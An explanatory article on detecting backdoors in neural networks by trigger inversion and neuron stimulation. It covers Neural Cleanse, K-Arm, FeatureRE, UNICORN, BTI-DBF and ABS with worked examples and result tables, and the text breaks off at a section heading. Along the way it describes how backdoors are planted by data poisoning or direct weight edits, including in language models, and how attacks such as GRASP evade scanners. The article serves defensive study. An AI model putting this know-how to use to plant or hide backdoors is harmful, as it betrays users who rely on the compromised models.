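# Detecting backdoors by stimulating neurons and ranking candidate triggers with gradients

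## What a backdoor scanner is given and what it must decide

A backdoor, also called a trojan, is hidden behaviour planted in a neural network that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. On all other inputs the network behaves normally. A backdoor scanner is a program that examines a trained network to decide whether it has a backdoor, ideally before anyone relies on it. Much of the early work on both attacks and defences concerns image classifiers, where a person can recognise a trigger by looking at it.

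Training a large network can take weeks on many processors, so users often pay a cloud service to do it or download a network that a stranger has trained. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) showed in *BadNets* that a dishonest trainer could return a network with a hidden backdoor. Their street sign classifier lost less than 1% of its accuracy on ordinary signs, but it read a stop sign with a sticker on it as a speed limit sign.

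A simpler case is a classifier that sorts small photographs into ten classes, including airplane, deer and frog. Someone has planted a backdoor in it, so that stamping a yellow square on any picture makes the classifier output "airplane". The yellow square is the trigger, and airplane is the target class, the output the attacker wants. Liu, Lee and colleagues (2019) used classifiers of this kind in *ABS* to test their scanner, which stimulates neurons one at a time.

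### Neurons, logits and gradients

A network consists of layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple function, often one that turns negative sums into zero. The result is the neuron's activation for that input. The first layer works on pixel values. The last layer produces one raw score per class, called a logit, and a final step converts the logits into probabilities. The class with the highest logit is the network's answer.

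Training sets the network's weights by gradient descent, which reduces a number called the loss. The loss is larger the further the network's outputs are from the correct labels. For each weight, the gradient gives the direction and rate at which the loss changes when that weight changes slightly. Training computes the gradient, moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many thousands of times.

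A scanner can use the same arithmetic to compute how the loss changes when the input changes, while keeping the weights fixed. Suppose the scanner defines a loss that is low when the network answers "airplane", and the gradient for the blue value of one pixel is 0.2. Lowering that blue value by 0.01 then lowers the loss by about 0.002. Many such steps, over many pixels, can turn a random patch into one that makes the network more likely to answer "airplane". But the gradient only describes the effect of small changes, so the search can settle on a pattern that has a lower loss than similar patterns but looks nothing like the attacker's yellow square.

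### How the backdoor gets in

Attackers most often plant a backdoor by poisoning the training data. The attacker copies some training pictures, stamps a yellow square on the copies, changes their labels to "airplane" and trains the network on the mixture. The training procedure can stay the same. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2021) writes the loss as the sum of a term for the clean pictures and a term for the poisoned ones. Weights that make this sum small classify ordinary pictures correctly and classify pictures with the yellow square as airplanes.

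A backdoor attack can succeed with few poisoned pictures. Its strength is usually measured by the attack success rate, the share of inputs from other classes that the trigger sends to the target class. In an experiment on handwritten digits that Guo and colleagues review, an attacker who poisoned a tenth of the training set reached a success rate above 99%, while accuracy on clean digits fell by only 0.17%. In another, on face recognition, the trigger was a pair of black-framed glasses, and poisoning about one picture in ten thousand was enough for a success rate above 90%.

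The user's ordinary check doesn't detect the backdoor. A careful user measures the delivered network's accuracy on labelled pictures they have kept back, and rejects the network if the accuracy is too low. But none of those pictures has a yellow square on it, so the backdoor is never triggered. The attacker doesn't need to see the pictures to pass this check. The user also can't count on later training to remove the backdoor. When Gu and colleagues retrained a backdoored classifier of US signs to recognise Swedish ones, the new classifier performed 25% worse on average when the trigger was present.

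The other route is to change the weights of a network that someone else has trained. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks*, did this to a published face recognition network without any of its training data. They picked an inner neuron that the pixels in a chosen region could easily excite, then created the trigger by adjusting those pixels until the neuron's activation was very high. To replace the missing training data, they altered an average face until the network confidently assigned it to one person, and repeated this for each of the other people the network could recognize. They then retrained the layers between the chosen neuron and the output on these artificial faces, with and without the trigger. Across the networks they attacked, the error rate on the original data rose by 2.35% on average.

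Retraining is not strictly necessary either. The attack in *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) modifies the parameters of a pre-trained network directly. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of the US government's TrojAI programme, describe a comparable edit to language models that needs only 15 clean samples and their poisoned counterparts. Scanner designers therefore cannot assume that poisoned data ever existed. The 2021 paper also argues that no complete defence against hand-made changes is possible, just as no program can find and remove every piece of malicious code from other software. Even if that is right, a scanner that catches most backdoors would still be worth having.

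### What the scanner holds, and what it lacks

The scanner has the network's weights, so it can run the network on any input, read or overwrite any neuron's activation, and compute gradients. Guo and colleagues call a defence with this access "white-box", in contrast to a "black-box" defence, which has only inputs and outputs.

The scanner also has a few clean samples. ABS, the scanner of Liu and colleagues, can work with one picture per class, or ten pictures for the airplane classifier. *Neural Cleanse*, by Wang, Yao and colleagues, searches for a trigger for each class in turn, and assumes a set of correctly labelled samples and enough computing power to run the tests.

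The scanner is not given the training data, so it cannot search the pictures for yellow squares. It is not given the trigger or the target class either, and there may be no backdoor at all. Trying every possible patch is infeasible. Most of the triggers that Liu and colleagues planted covered about 6% of the picture. In a 32-by-32-pixel photograph, that is about 61 pixels, each with nearly 17 million possible colours, which gives more than 10^440 patches for a single shape in a single position.

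A scanner has to judge a whole model before any image containing the trigger has turned up. Some other defences have an easier job, such as a filter that runs alongside a working network and inspects each input as it arrives. If the attacker ever uses the backdoor, the filter has an image with the trigger in it to examine. Reese and colleagues say scanning is needed in practice because many organisations get their models from vendors or public repositories and know little or nothing about how they were trained.

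Deciding whether somebody planted a backdoor is also difficult because that is a fact about the model's history, and the scanner has only the finished model. If it finds a pattern that sends pictures to "airplane", it still has to infer whether anyone put the pattern there. A clean model, one in which nobody has planted a backdoor, can also contain something that behaves much like a trigger. Gu and colleagues pointed to "universal" perturbations, single alterations that fool an untampered network on many different images. These complicate the distinction Wang and colleagues later drew between backdoor triggers, which work on arbitrary images, and adversarial alterations, which fool an untampered network on one particular image.

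### One trigger for almost any input

Most scanners assume that a single trigger works on almost any input. For example, the yellow square should make the model classify a deer, a frog or a truck as an airplane. Liu and colleagues state this assumption as a condition of their method, and Wang and colleagues include it in their definition of a backdoor.

If the scanner assumes that the trigger works on any picture, it can start its search from any clean one, which is why ten pictures may be enough. The assumption also gives the scanner a way to test a candidate trigger. An alteration that makes the network mislabel one photograph of a deer is weak evidence of a backdoor, because such alterations are easy to find for clean models too. The evidence is much stronger if the same patch also makes the network give that wrong label to pictures from the other eight classes.

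Attackers can make triggers that work on only one source class, as Reese and colleagues describe. The builders of the test models did this by also stamping the trigger on pictures of other classes and leaving the correct labels in place. A scanner that expects a trigger to work on pictures of every class can easily dismiss such a trigger as a failure.

### The stages of a scan

A scan has five stages. The scanner chooses where to look, builds candidate triggers, ranks them, tests the best ones on inputs it has not yet used, and gives a verdict.

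Neuron stimulation narrows the search from the whole network to a few suspect neurons. The scanner runs the network on a clean picture, sets one neuron to a range of unusual activations while holding the rest of its layer fixed, and records the logits. If some value lifts one class, such as "airplane", far above every other class on every test picture, the neuron is suspect. This does not yield a trigger, because the pixels that would produce that activation are still unknown. Neural Cleanse, the scanner by Wang and colleagues, skips stimulation and treats every class in turn as the possible target.

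Gradients do the constructing. Working backwards from the model to a pattern that acts as a trigger is called trigger inversion. For images, the scanner usually adjusts two arrays at once: a pattern of colours, and a mask that says which parts of the picture the pattern replaces. For each pixel,

new value = (1 − mask) × original value + mask × pattern value

so a mask of 0 leaves the pixel alone and a mask of 1 overwrites it. Gradient descent then changes mask and pattern together to lower a loss. In what Reese and colleagues call input-based inversion, the loss rewards the target class directly. In neuron-based inversion it rewards a high activation of the suspect neuron. Both kinds commonly add a penalty for large masks, since a patch that covers the entire picture could make it look like an airplane without any backdoor.

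A scanner can rank finished candidate triggers, for example by how few pixels each one needs. Gradients can also help with ranking, especially in text. A word can't be changed gradually like a pixel's color, so a scanner may use the gradient to estimate which word substitutions would lower the loss most and then try only those. The order of the stages can vary. ABS ranks neurons first, keeps the ten most suspicious, and then constructs a trigger for each.

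The scanner then tests each trigger on unused inputs, because a patch that gradient descent has fitted to three pictures may depend on a quirk of those three. Liu and colleagues build each trigger on 30% of the samples they have and measure its attack success rate on the other 70%. They call this rate the REASR, the attack success rate of the reverse-engineered trigger.

To decide whether a model has a backdoor, the scanner needs a baseline, which both ABS and Neural Cleanse take from the model itself. ABS computes the REASR for 100 randomly chosen neurons and flags the model if a suspect neuron's score is far outside their range. Neural Cleanse compares the sizes of the triggers it has found for the different classes and flags the model if one is much smaller than the rest.

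### Counting the errors

A scanner can go wrong by flagging a clean model or by passing a backdoored one. Take an invented trial on 100 models:

| | Scanner flags | Scanner passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored models | 34 | 6 | 40 |
| Clean models | 3 | 57 | 60 |

The false positive rate is the share of clean models that the scanner flags, here 3 out of 60, or 5%. The false negative rate is the share of backdoored models that it fails to flag, here 6 out of 40, or 15%. Guo and colleagues use the complements, which here are a true negative rate of 95% and a true positive rate of 85%. Overall accuracy, here 91 models out of 100, doesn't show that the scanner missed roughly one backdoor in seven.

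These rates are measured over models and are easy to confuse with the attack success rate, which is measured over inputs to a single model. With an attack success rate of 99%, the yellow square works on nearly every picture, but a scanner may or may not find it.

Most scanners give each model a score and flag the model if its score exceeds a threshold. Raising the threshold can reduce false alarms, but it can also cause the scanner to miss more backdoored models. The AUC (area under the curve) doesn't depend on the threshold. It is the probability that a random backdoored model scores higher than a random clean one, with ties counting as half. Suppose three backdoored models score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and three clean ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The backdoored model scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect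 ordering gives 1. The AUC doesn't show where to set the threshold. With these six scores, it is 0.89 whether the threshold is 0.05, which flags every model, or 0.95, which flags none.

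## Searching for an image trigger class by class with gradients

Neural Cleanse, which Wang and colleagues published in 2019, runs one gradient search for each class, so the airplane classifier needs ten searches. One looks for the smallest patch that makes the classifier label every picture "airplane", another does the same for "frog", and so on. Neural Cleanse flags any class with an unusually small patch as the attacker's target.

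### Building one trigger

To stamp a candidate trigger on a picture x, Neural Cleanse uses the blending rule from the previous section:

x' = x · (1 − mask) + trigger · mask

The trigger array holds a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel. The mask holds only one number per pixel, so it blends in all three colours by the same proportion. An attacker's mask usually contains only zeros and ones, because a sticker either covers a pixel or doesn't. Wang and colleagues also allow every value in between, because gradient descent only works on values that can change by small amounts.

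The search then minimises

loss = misclassification + λ · mask size

The first term is the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the class under test. If that class is "airplane", the term is close to 0 when the network gives "airplane" a probability near 100% for a stamped picture, and about 4.6 when the probability is 1%. The mask size is the sum of all the mask values, so 16 fully covered pixels count the same as 160 pixels covered at 10%. λ sets how much misclassification the search trades for a smaller mask. Neural Cleanse adjusts λ during the search so that the trigger still makes the network classify more than 99% of the clean pictures as the class under test.

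Each step changes both arrays. Let g be the gradient of the misclassification term with respect to one colour value of the stamped picture. By the chain rule, the gradient for the trigger value there is g · mask. The gradient for the mask value is g · (trigger − x), summed over the three colours, plus λ. In a grey picture, which has only one colour value per pixel, if x is 0.5, the trigger is 0.9, the mask is 0.1, g is −0.2 and λ is 0.01, the mask's gradient is −0.2 × 0.4 + 0.01 = −0.07. Gradient descent therefore raises the mask at that pixel, and the trigger shows more strongly. At a pixel that has no effect on the model's output, g is 0, so the gradient is just λ and the mask falls towards 0. After many steps, the mask should cover only the pixels that help cause the misclassification.

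### Why a planted trigger should be small

The attacker has already supplied one solution to the airplane search. The yellow square sends almost any picture to "airplane", so the smallest patch that does this can't be larger than the yellow square. Nobody has prepared a shortcut to "frog". A patch that turns ships, horses and trucks into frogs has to outweigh everything in those pictures that points to the right answer, and that should take many more pixels. Wang and colleagues write this as

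smallest change for the target class ≤ size of the planted trigger ≪ smallest change for any other class

The first inequality follows almost directly from the definition of a backdoor, provided the trigger works on every picture. The second depends on assumptions about how attackers behave and how networks learn. Attackers prefer small triggers because people notice large ones, but they could still use a large one. A clean network may also have a class that is unusually easy to reach.

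### The outlier test

Neural Cleanse ranks its candidate triggers by mask size and tests whether the smallest is an outlier. The test uses the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of the sizes from their own median. For each class,

anomaly index = |size − median| / (1.4826 × MAD)

The constant 1.4826 puts the MAD on the same scale as a standard deviation when the sizes follow a normal distribution. Neural Cleanse flags a class if its index is above 2 and its mask is smaller than the median.

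Suppose the ten searches on the airplane classifier give these invented mask sizes:

| Class | Mask size | Distance from median | Anomaly index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 14 | 68 | 4.17 |
| Cat | 62 | 20 | 1.23 |
| Bird | 71 | 11 | 0.67 |
| Dog | 75 | 7 | 0.43 |
| Deer | 80 | 2 | 0.12 |
| Horse | 84 | 2 | 0.12 |
| Frog | 88 | 6 | 0.37 |
| Automobile | 93 | 11 | 0.67 |
| Ship | 97 | 15 | 0.92 |
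| Truck | 118 | 36 | 2.21 |

The median size is 82, halfway between 80 and 84. The distances from the median, in order, are 2, 2, 6, 7, 11, 11, 15, 20, 36 and 68, so the MAD is 11 and the divisor is 1.4826 × 11 = 16.31. Airplane's index is 68 / 16.31 = 4.17, and Neural Cleanse flags it. Truck's index is also above 2, but its mask is unusually large, which only means that the class is hard to reach.

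An ordinary mean and standard deviation would make the airplane mask stand out less, at only about 2.4 standard deviations below the mean, because its own small size pulls the mean down and widens the spread. The median and the MAD hardly change with a single extreme value, but they do change if many classes have backdoors. When Wang and colleagues planted separate backdoors for more than eight of the 43 classes in a traffic sign classifier, the test became unreliable, although the searches still rebuilt every trigger.

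### What Neural Cleanse found

Wang and colleagues tested the method on six backdoored networks and their clean counterparts. They had backdoored four of the networks themselves, one each for digits, traffic signs and two sets of faces, using a white square covering about 1% of the picture as the trigger. The other two were face recognition networks from the *Trojaning Attack* work, with triggers covering 7%. The anomaly index was above 3 for every backdoored network and below 2 for every clean one.

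Six clean networks are too few to estimate a false positive rate. If mask sizes in a clean network followed a normal distribution, each class would have about a 2.3% chance of falling far enough below the median to be flagged. A network with ten classes would then have roughly a 21% chance of a false alarm. Real mask sizes may not follow that distribution, but the test did wrongly flag 23 other classes along with the true target in a backdoored face network with 1,283 classes.

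The reconstructed triggers worked at least as well as the originals, with success rates above 97.5%, but didn't always resemble them. For the digits, the planted square had 16 pixels and the rebuilt mask had a size of 12, in the same corner. For the two *Trojaning Attack* networks, the planted triggers had about 3,500 pixels, while the rebuilt ones had sizes of 311 and 574 and appeared elsewhere in the picture. The search returns the smallest pattern that sets off the backdoor, which can be smaller than the one the attacker used. In all six networks, the rebuilt trigger strongly activated the same inner neurons as the original. A rebuilt trigger is therefore good evidence that a backdoor exists, but weaker evidence of what the original trigger looks like.

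### Why gradient descent reaches the trigger

The size argument shows that a small trigger exists, but not that gradient descent will find it among more than 10^440 possible patches. Reese and colleagues describe work in the TrojAI programme that attributes the success of gradient search to a low change rate, meaning that a backdoored network's output tends to change slowly around an input that carries the trigger.

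Suppose the complete yellow square gives "airplane" a probability of 99%, the square with a quarter of its pixels missing gives 90%, and half the square gives 40%. A search that has found half the square can then use the gradient to see that adding another yellow pixel would lower the loss. The trigger is at the bottom of a wide basin in the loss, and a search that starts anywhere in the basin can reach it by following the gradient. If one wrong pixel were instead enough to drop the probability from 99% to 1%, the loss would be almost flat everywhere except at the exact square, and the gradient would not help the search find it.

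The Neural Cleanse experiments fit this account. Rebuilt triggers with missing pixels and the wrong colours still worked, so the networks had learned to respond to patterns other than the exact white square. Ordinary poisoning makes this likely, because the training data has no examples that train the network to ignore a nearly correct trigger.

Ordinary attacks tend to produce a wide basin, but an attacker can avoid this. The same TrojAI researchers built an attack called GRASP, short for gradient shaping, which alters the change rate around the trigger. It evaded gradient-based scanners while the backdoor kept working. Reese and colleagues write that GRASP reduces the change rate. This seems inconsistent with their own explanation, since a trigger should be harder to find when the output changes faster around it.

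### Choosing which class to search next

Neural Cleanse takes as long to search each class the backdoor doesn't target as it does to search the target class. For the face network with 1,283 classes, each search took 14.6 seconds on one graphics processor, and the whole scan took 5.2 hours. For more complicated networks, a full scan could take up to 17 days. Scanning for backdoors that work on only one source class takes far longer, because the scanner has to search every ordered pair of classes, which means 90 pairs for ten classes and 999,000 for 1,000 classes.

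Wang and colleagues proposed running every search for a few steps, then finishing only those with the smallest masks so far. On the 1,283-class network, this cut the time to 1.3 hours and still found the target. But an early ranking can be wrong. In *Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2021) found that after two rounds of searching, the true target had the smallest trigger in only 60–70% of the backdoored networks they sampled. In most of the others, the target's trigger became the smallest only in later rounds.

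The K-Arm scanner never permanently drops a class. It borrows from the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler must choose which slot machine's arm to pull next while still learning what each machine pays. In K-Arm, an arm is one search, either for a target class or for a pair of classes. A pull is one round of optimisation, which must produce a smaller trigger than before while keeping the success rate above 99%.

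K-Arm first gives every arm two rounds. Before each later round it draws a random number. With probability 0.7 it picks the arm with the highest score, and with probability 0.3 it picks any arm at random, so that a target with a slow start gets another chance. The score is

score = (first trigger size − current size) / time spent + 100,000 / current size

The first part rewards a trigger that has been shrinking quickly, and the second rewards one that is already small. The printed formula subtracts the sizes in the opposite order, which would penalise shrinking, but the surrounding explanation makes the intention clear. Suppose that, in a classifier of larger pictures, the airplane trigger has shrunk from 3,000 to 2,000 in ten seconds and the frog trigger from 1,100 to 1,000. Airplane scores 100 + 50 = 150 and frog scores 10 + 100 = 110, so K-Arm continues with airplane, although its trigger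 is still twice as large. With this schedule, the true target ended up with the smallest trigger in about 90% of the sampled networks, a higher share than without it.

The first two rounds take a lot of computation when there are many arms, so K-Arm can screen the arms beforehand. Poisoned training pictures labeled "airplane" still contain deer, trucks and frogs, so the network learns a weak link between those things and "airplane", and the airplane logit is slightly high even on clean pictures. When K-Arm looks for a trigger that works on every class, it keeps a target only if the target's logit is in the top quarter for at least 65% of the clean samples. On networks with 1,000 classes, this left 20 arms. An attacker who knows about the screening can train the network to keep the target's logit low. On ten small classifiers, doing this strongly enough cut K-Arm's detection accuracy from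 100% to 40%, but it also cut the classifiers' accuracy from 80.0% to 65.5%, which a user would probably notice.

K-Arm also replaces the outlier test with a fixed limit. It flags a network if the smallest trigger has a size below 300, or below 350 for networks trained on ImageNet, a large photo collection with 1,000 classes. K-Arm therefore doesn't need a full set of masks to compare, but someone has to choose the limit using networks already known to be clean or backdoored. For pairs of classes, K-Arm also searches in both directions, because two classes that merely look alike tend to have small triggers both ways.

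Shen and colleagues compared the methods on 3,231 networks from the first four rounds of the TrojAI competition. These networks classify artificial traffic signs set against street scenes. All the triggers in this comparison were coloured polygons.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse, accuracy | 72% | did not finish | did not finish | did not finish |
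| Neural Cleanse, seconds per network | 624 | over 30,000 | over 30,000 | over 30,000 |
| Neural Cleanse with the shortcut, accuracy | 71% | 51% | 58% | 55% |
| Neural Cleanse with the shortcut, seconds | 508 | 3,708 | 3,482 | 3,210 |
| K-Arm, accuracy | 90% | 89% | 91% | 89% |
| K-Arm, seconds | 276 | 341 | 291 | 204 |

With the shortcut, Neural Cleanse was barely more accurate than chance from round 2 onwards. Much of K-Arm's accuracy in those rounds came from the two-way search. Without it, K-Arm with screening took about half as long but was only 75–80% accurate. On the competition's hidden test networks, where the triggers also included photo filters, K-Arm reached an AUC of 0.90 or 0.91 in every round.

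Reese and colleagues report a 62–99% reduction in scanning time compared with Neural Cleanse and ABS, the neuron-stimulating scanner. The 99% reduction was on networks with many pairs of classes to search. In round 1, scanning time fell by only about half.

### Making the search smoother

K-Arm chooses which classes to search further, but it still adjusts a mask and a trigger together, as Neural Cleanse does, and each can keep the other from improving. The gradient for a trigger value is g · mask, so where the mask is near 0, the colour underneath hardly changes. The gradient in turn doesn't push the mask up until that colour is useful. The search can therefore settle in a local optimum, a pattern that no small change improves although a much better one exists.

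*Better Trigger Inversion Optimization in Backdoor Scanning* (Tao, Shen and colleagues, 2022) showed how this affects the results. They used Neural Cleanse to search for a trigger that would make a clean network classify planes as dogs. The trigger it found changed 725 pixels, most of them very faintly, and worked on 66% of the pictures. As they removed faint changes, the success rate fell quickly once only about 150 changed pixels were left. Their own method found a trigger that changed 39 pixels and worked on 83% of the pictures.

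They drop the mask altogether. Each colour value gets two adjustable numbers, one for brightening and one for darkening. A number b produces a change of

½ · (tanh(b) + 1) · largest possible change

The function tanh is an S-shaped curve from −1 to 1, so this expression runs from no change to the largest possible change and is almost flat at both ends. A pixel that doesn't help moves onto the flat part near zero and stays there, but the gradient can still bring it back if it becomes useful later. If a single tanh covered both directions, the pixel's original value would be at the midpoint, where the curve is steepest, and the search would rarely settle there. The penalty for trigger size now adds up the values of these curves instead of mask values.

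On eight pairs of ImageNet classes in a clean network, the new triggers changed about 580 pixels on average and worked on 62% of unseen pictures, compared with about 26,000 pixels and 42% for triggers from Neural Cleanse. The new search also took less than half the time. The pixel counts slightly overstate the new method's advantage, because a barely altered pixel counts as much as a heavily altered one, and the Neural Cleanse triggers consist largely of barely altered pixels.

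Detection improved much less, with accuracy rising by 2% from close to 90% when Tao and colleagues put their search inside K-Arm and ran it on 300 TrojAI networks. Better triggers help a scanner only if they widen the gap between backdoored and clean networks, and this search also finds smaller triggers in clean ones.

The gap did widen for an attack called WaNet, whose trigger is a slight warping of the whole picture. Neural Cleanse missed all four WaNet networks, giving them anomaly indices between 1.03 and 1.74, while the new search gave indices between 2.25 and 3.15. Tao and colleagues found that the networks had learned to respond to small details that warping creates, such as curly lines, which a small patch could imitate.

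TopoTrigger, another method from the TrojAI programme, adds a penalty for each disconnected piece of the mask, because a sticker is normally in one piece. It also produces several different candidate triggers for each network.

### Triggers that are not patches

WaNet warps each picture differently, so its trigger has no fixed colours or position, and no single pair of mask and trigger arrays can reproduce it. The same is true of photo filters and of attacks that generate a new pattern for every picture. Between 2022 and 2024, researchers extended trigger inversion to these attacks by moving the search away from raw pixels.

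In *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* (2022), Wang, Mei and colleagues, a different group from the one behind Neural Cleanse, looked at what these triggers do inside the network. They trained networks with six kinds of backdoor and compared activations in the last convolutional layer, the last of the layers that scan the picture for local patterns. Pictures with the trigger had similar activations in the small set of neurons most important to the backdoor, while most of their other activations varied with the pictures' contents. If a layer has 500 neurons and the trigger fixes the values of 15, then the activations for all pictures with the trigger lie in one flat slice of the space of possible activations, which the paper calls a hyperplane.

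Their scanner, FeatureRE, searches for the slice. It cuts the network in two at that layer and applies the blending rule to the activations:

new activations = (1 − mask) · clean activations + mask · trigger activations

The rest of the network should then output the target class. Unlike pixel colours, activations have no natural limits, so the search could easily reach values that no picture produces. To prevent this, FeatureRE trains a small second network that alters pictures, and uses the average activations of the altered pictures as the trigger activations. The altered pictures must stay close to the originals, their activations under the mask must be nearly the same for every picture, and the mask must be small. FeatureRE flags the network if the resulting trigger succeeds on more than 80% of inputs, without comparing sizes across classes. Its detection accuracy averaged 93% over four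 datasets and seven attacks.

The group's next method, from Wang, Mei and colleagues (2023), in *UNICORN*, keeps the idea of a fixed patch but looks for a different way of describing the picture in which the trigger becomes one:

x' = φ⁻¹((1 − mask) · φ(x) + mask · trigger)

Here φ converts the picture into another representation and φ⁻¹ converts it back. For a yellow square, φ leaves the picture unchanged and the formula reduces to the one in Neural Cleanse. For other triggers, UNICORN has to find φ along with the mask and the trigger, and it trains two networks to serve as φ and φ⁻¹. Applying φ and then φ⁻¹ must return nearly the same picture, the mask may cover at most 10% of the new representation, and the stamped picture must look much like the original. UNICORN also combines the activations that the trigger seems to control with the remaining activations from an unrelated picture, and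 the classifier must still choose the target class. In one set of tests, the rebuilt triggers succeeded on 94% of pictures with this last requirement and 65% without it.

UNICORN's rebuilt triggers had an average success rate of 95.60% across all the networks and attacks tested. On WaNet, the rate was 99.95% for UNICORN and 61.90% for Neural Cleanse. All these networks had backdoors, though. A search flexible enough to imitate warps and filters might also find a working "trigger" in a clean network, and these success rates don't measure how often that happens.

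BTI-DBF, a 2024 method, searches for a trigger without going through the classes one by one. *BAN* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes the method as looking for a mask that splits the activations just before the final layer into two groups. The network should answer correctly from the first group alone and wrongly from the second. BTI-DBF then trains a generator to alter pictures so that the first group stays the same and the second changes as much as possible. The search doesn't use a target class, so the number of searches doesn't grow with the number of classes. On a small photo classifier, BTI-DBF took 77 seconds and FeatureRE took 298.

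Xu and colleagues found a flaw in the splitting step. Nothing limits the size of the mask, so the search can put nearly every activation in the first group and leave the second almost empty. They added a penalty on mask size and tested both versions, along with the earlier scanners, on 20 networks for each attack. The table shows how many of the 20 each scanner flagged:

| | No backdoor | Patch | Faint overlay | WaNet warp | New pattern per picture | Reduced colours |
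|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 0 | 20 | 20 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| FeatureRE | 2 | 14 | 20 | 15 | 15 | 12 |
| UNICORN | 6 | 18 | 19 | 20 | 11 | 17 |
| BTI-DBF | 0 | 5 | 0 | 7 | 19 | 20 |
| BTI-DBF with the penalty | 0 | 18 | 20 | 18 | 20 | 20 |

Xu and colleagues were presenting a competing scanner, so they had no special reason to tune these methods well. Still, the newer methods, which can find a wider range of triggers, clearly raised more false alarms. Of 60 clean networks across three designs, Neural Cleanse flagged none, BTI-DBF with the penalty flagged 9, FeatureRE 10 and UNICORN 20. A false positive rate of one in three would make UNICORN's verdict hard to act on, however well its triggers work.

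The newer methods were also worse at detecting patch backdoors, the simplest attack. FeatureRE missed six of the 20 in the table, while Neural Cleanse missed none. Xu and colleagues suggest that a patch affects the inner activations less than a warp does, so a search that favours strong internal features can miss it. This is a reason to keep running the old pixel search alongside the newer ones.

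## Stimulating neurons one at a time to find suspects

A search that starts from the pixels can find a natural feature of the target class instead of the trigger. Liu and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse on a backdoored classifier like the one in the airplane example, with a yellow rectangle as the trigger. Depending on the random starting point, the search for "airplane" had a 60% chance of producing something close to the rectangle and a 40% chance of producing what is probably a wing. Both patterns push the network towards "airplane", so a search guided only by the network's output can easily stop at the wrong one.

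Artificial Brain Stimulation (ABS) looks for signs of a backdoor inside the network before it builds any trigger. It is named after a nineteenth-century technique in which researchers apply an electric current to selected brain cells and watch how the person or animal reacts. ABS stimulates artificial neurons by overwriting their activations, so it can imitate a trigger's effect on a neuron without having the trigger.

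### The neuron stimulation function

ABS first stores every neuron's activation on a clean picture. It then replaces one neuron's activation with a number x and keeps the rest of the layer at the stored values. Repeating this for many values of x gives one curve of logits per class, which Liu and colleagues call the neuron stimulation function:

Z_c(x) = the logit of class c when the chosen neuron's activation is x

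The curve also depends on the picture, because the picture determines the stored values. With ten pictures, ten classes and 1,000 neurons, there are 100,000 curves.

Liu and colleagues illustrate the idea with a network that has two classes, airplane and car, and a backdoor whose target is car. On a clean picture, neuron α has an activation of 20, its neighbour β has one of 0, and the car output is 0.1. When the picture carries the trigger, α's activation is 70. ABS isn't given this value, but it can raise α from 20 while holding β at 0. The car output then peaks sharply at about 1.2 when α is near 70. Varying β produces no such peak. If α's peak also appears on pictures of other classes, α is a suspect neuron.

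### Why the curve is made of straight segments

The neurons in this example turn negative sums into zero with the ReLU function, relu(s) = max(s, 0). Suppose that α feeds two neurons in the next layer, γ and θ, each with a weight of 1. Everything else that enters γ and θ stays constant, namely β's stored activation times its weight and the constant that each neuron adds. Let these amounts total −60 for γ and −70 for θ. Then

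γ(x) = relu(x − 60)

θ(x) = relu(x − 70)

Each function has two straight pieces, which meet at what Liu and colleagues call a turn point. The turn points here are 60 and 70. In general, if the weight is w and the constant total is c, the turn point is at x = −c / w.

In the layer after that, let a neuron κ receive γ with a weight of 1 and θ with a weight of −2, so that

κ(x) = relu(γ(x) − 2θ(x))

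The turn points of γ and θ divide the values of x into ranges, and in each range the sum inside κ is a straight line:

| Range of x | γ | θ | γ − 2θ | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 60 to 70 | x − 60 | 0 | x − 60 | x − 60 |
| 70 to 80 | x − 60 | x − 70 | 80 − x | 80 − x |
| Above 80 | x − 60 | x − 70 | 80 − x | 0 |

The last turn point, 80, is new. It appears because 80 − x is negative above 80, so κ's own ReLU outputs zero. If the car logit is 0.1 + 0.11 × κ, it is 0.1 when x is 20, rises to 1.2 at 70, and returns to 0.1 from 80 onwards. These invented weights reproduce the peak in the paper's example.

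The same reasoning works for any number of layers. Adding straight lines gives another straight line, and a ReLU can only bend a line where it crosses zero. The curve is therefore continuous and made of straight segments, so its turn points, its values there, and the slopes at its two ends describe it completely.

### How many segments there can be

A straight line that isn't flat crosses zero only once, so each ReLU neuron can add at most one turning point to each segment from the previous layer. A layer of N neurons can therefore cut each segment into up to N + 1 pieces, and k such layers can produce up to (N + 1)^k segments. For three layers of 100 neurons, the limit is 101³, or about a million segments. Liu and colleagues give the computation needed to find the exact curve as O(N^k).

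Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, reached the same bound for the closely related problem of computing a ReLU network's exact output at every point on a straight line between two inputs. Stimulating a neuron is a case of this, because changing one activation while fixing the others means moving along a straight line in that layer's activation space. They found that in practice most neurons stay on or stay off along the whole line and so add no turn points. Their method often finished within seconds on networks with more than 60,000 neurons.

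*Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) explains why the worst case is rare. A network of 34 neurons can be designed so that its output zigzags 1,024 times, but adding a little random noise to its weights removes most of the zigzags. Hanin and Rolnick proved that, for networks with random weights, the average number of segments along a line is proportional to the number of neurons. When they trained networks to recognise handwritten digits, the number stayed close to that level throughout training. By this estimate, three layers of 100 neurons would give a few hundred segments, far fewer than a million.

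A single exact curve is therefore usually practical to compute, but a scanner needs many of them. With 10,000 neurons and ten pictures, it needs 100,000 curves, which would take about 28 hours at one second each. Liu and colleagues implemented the exact method and found that it took hours to scan a complex network, which they considered too slow for a practical scanner.

### Sampling the curve instead

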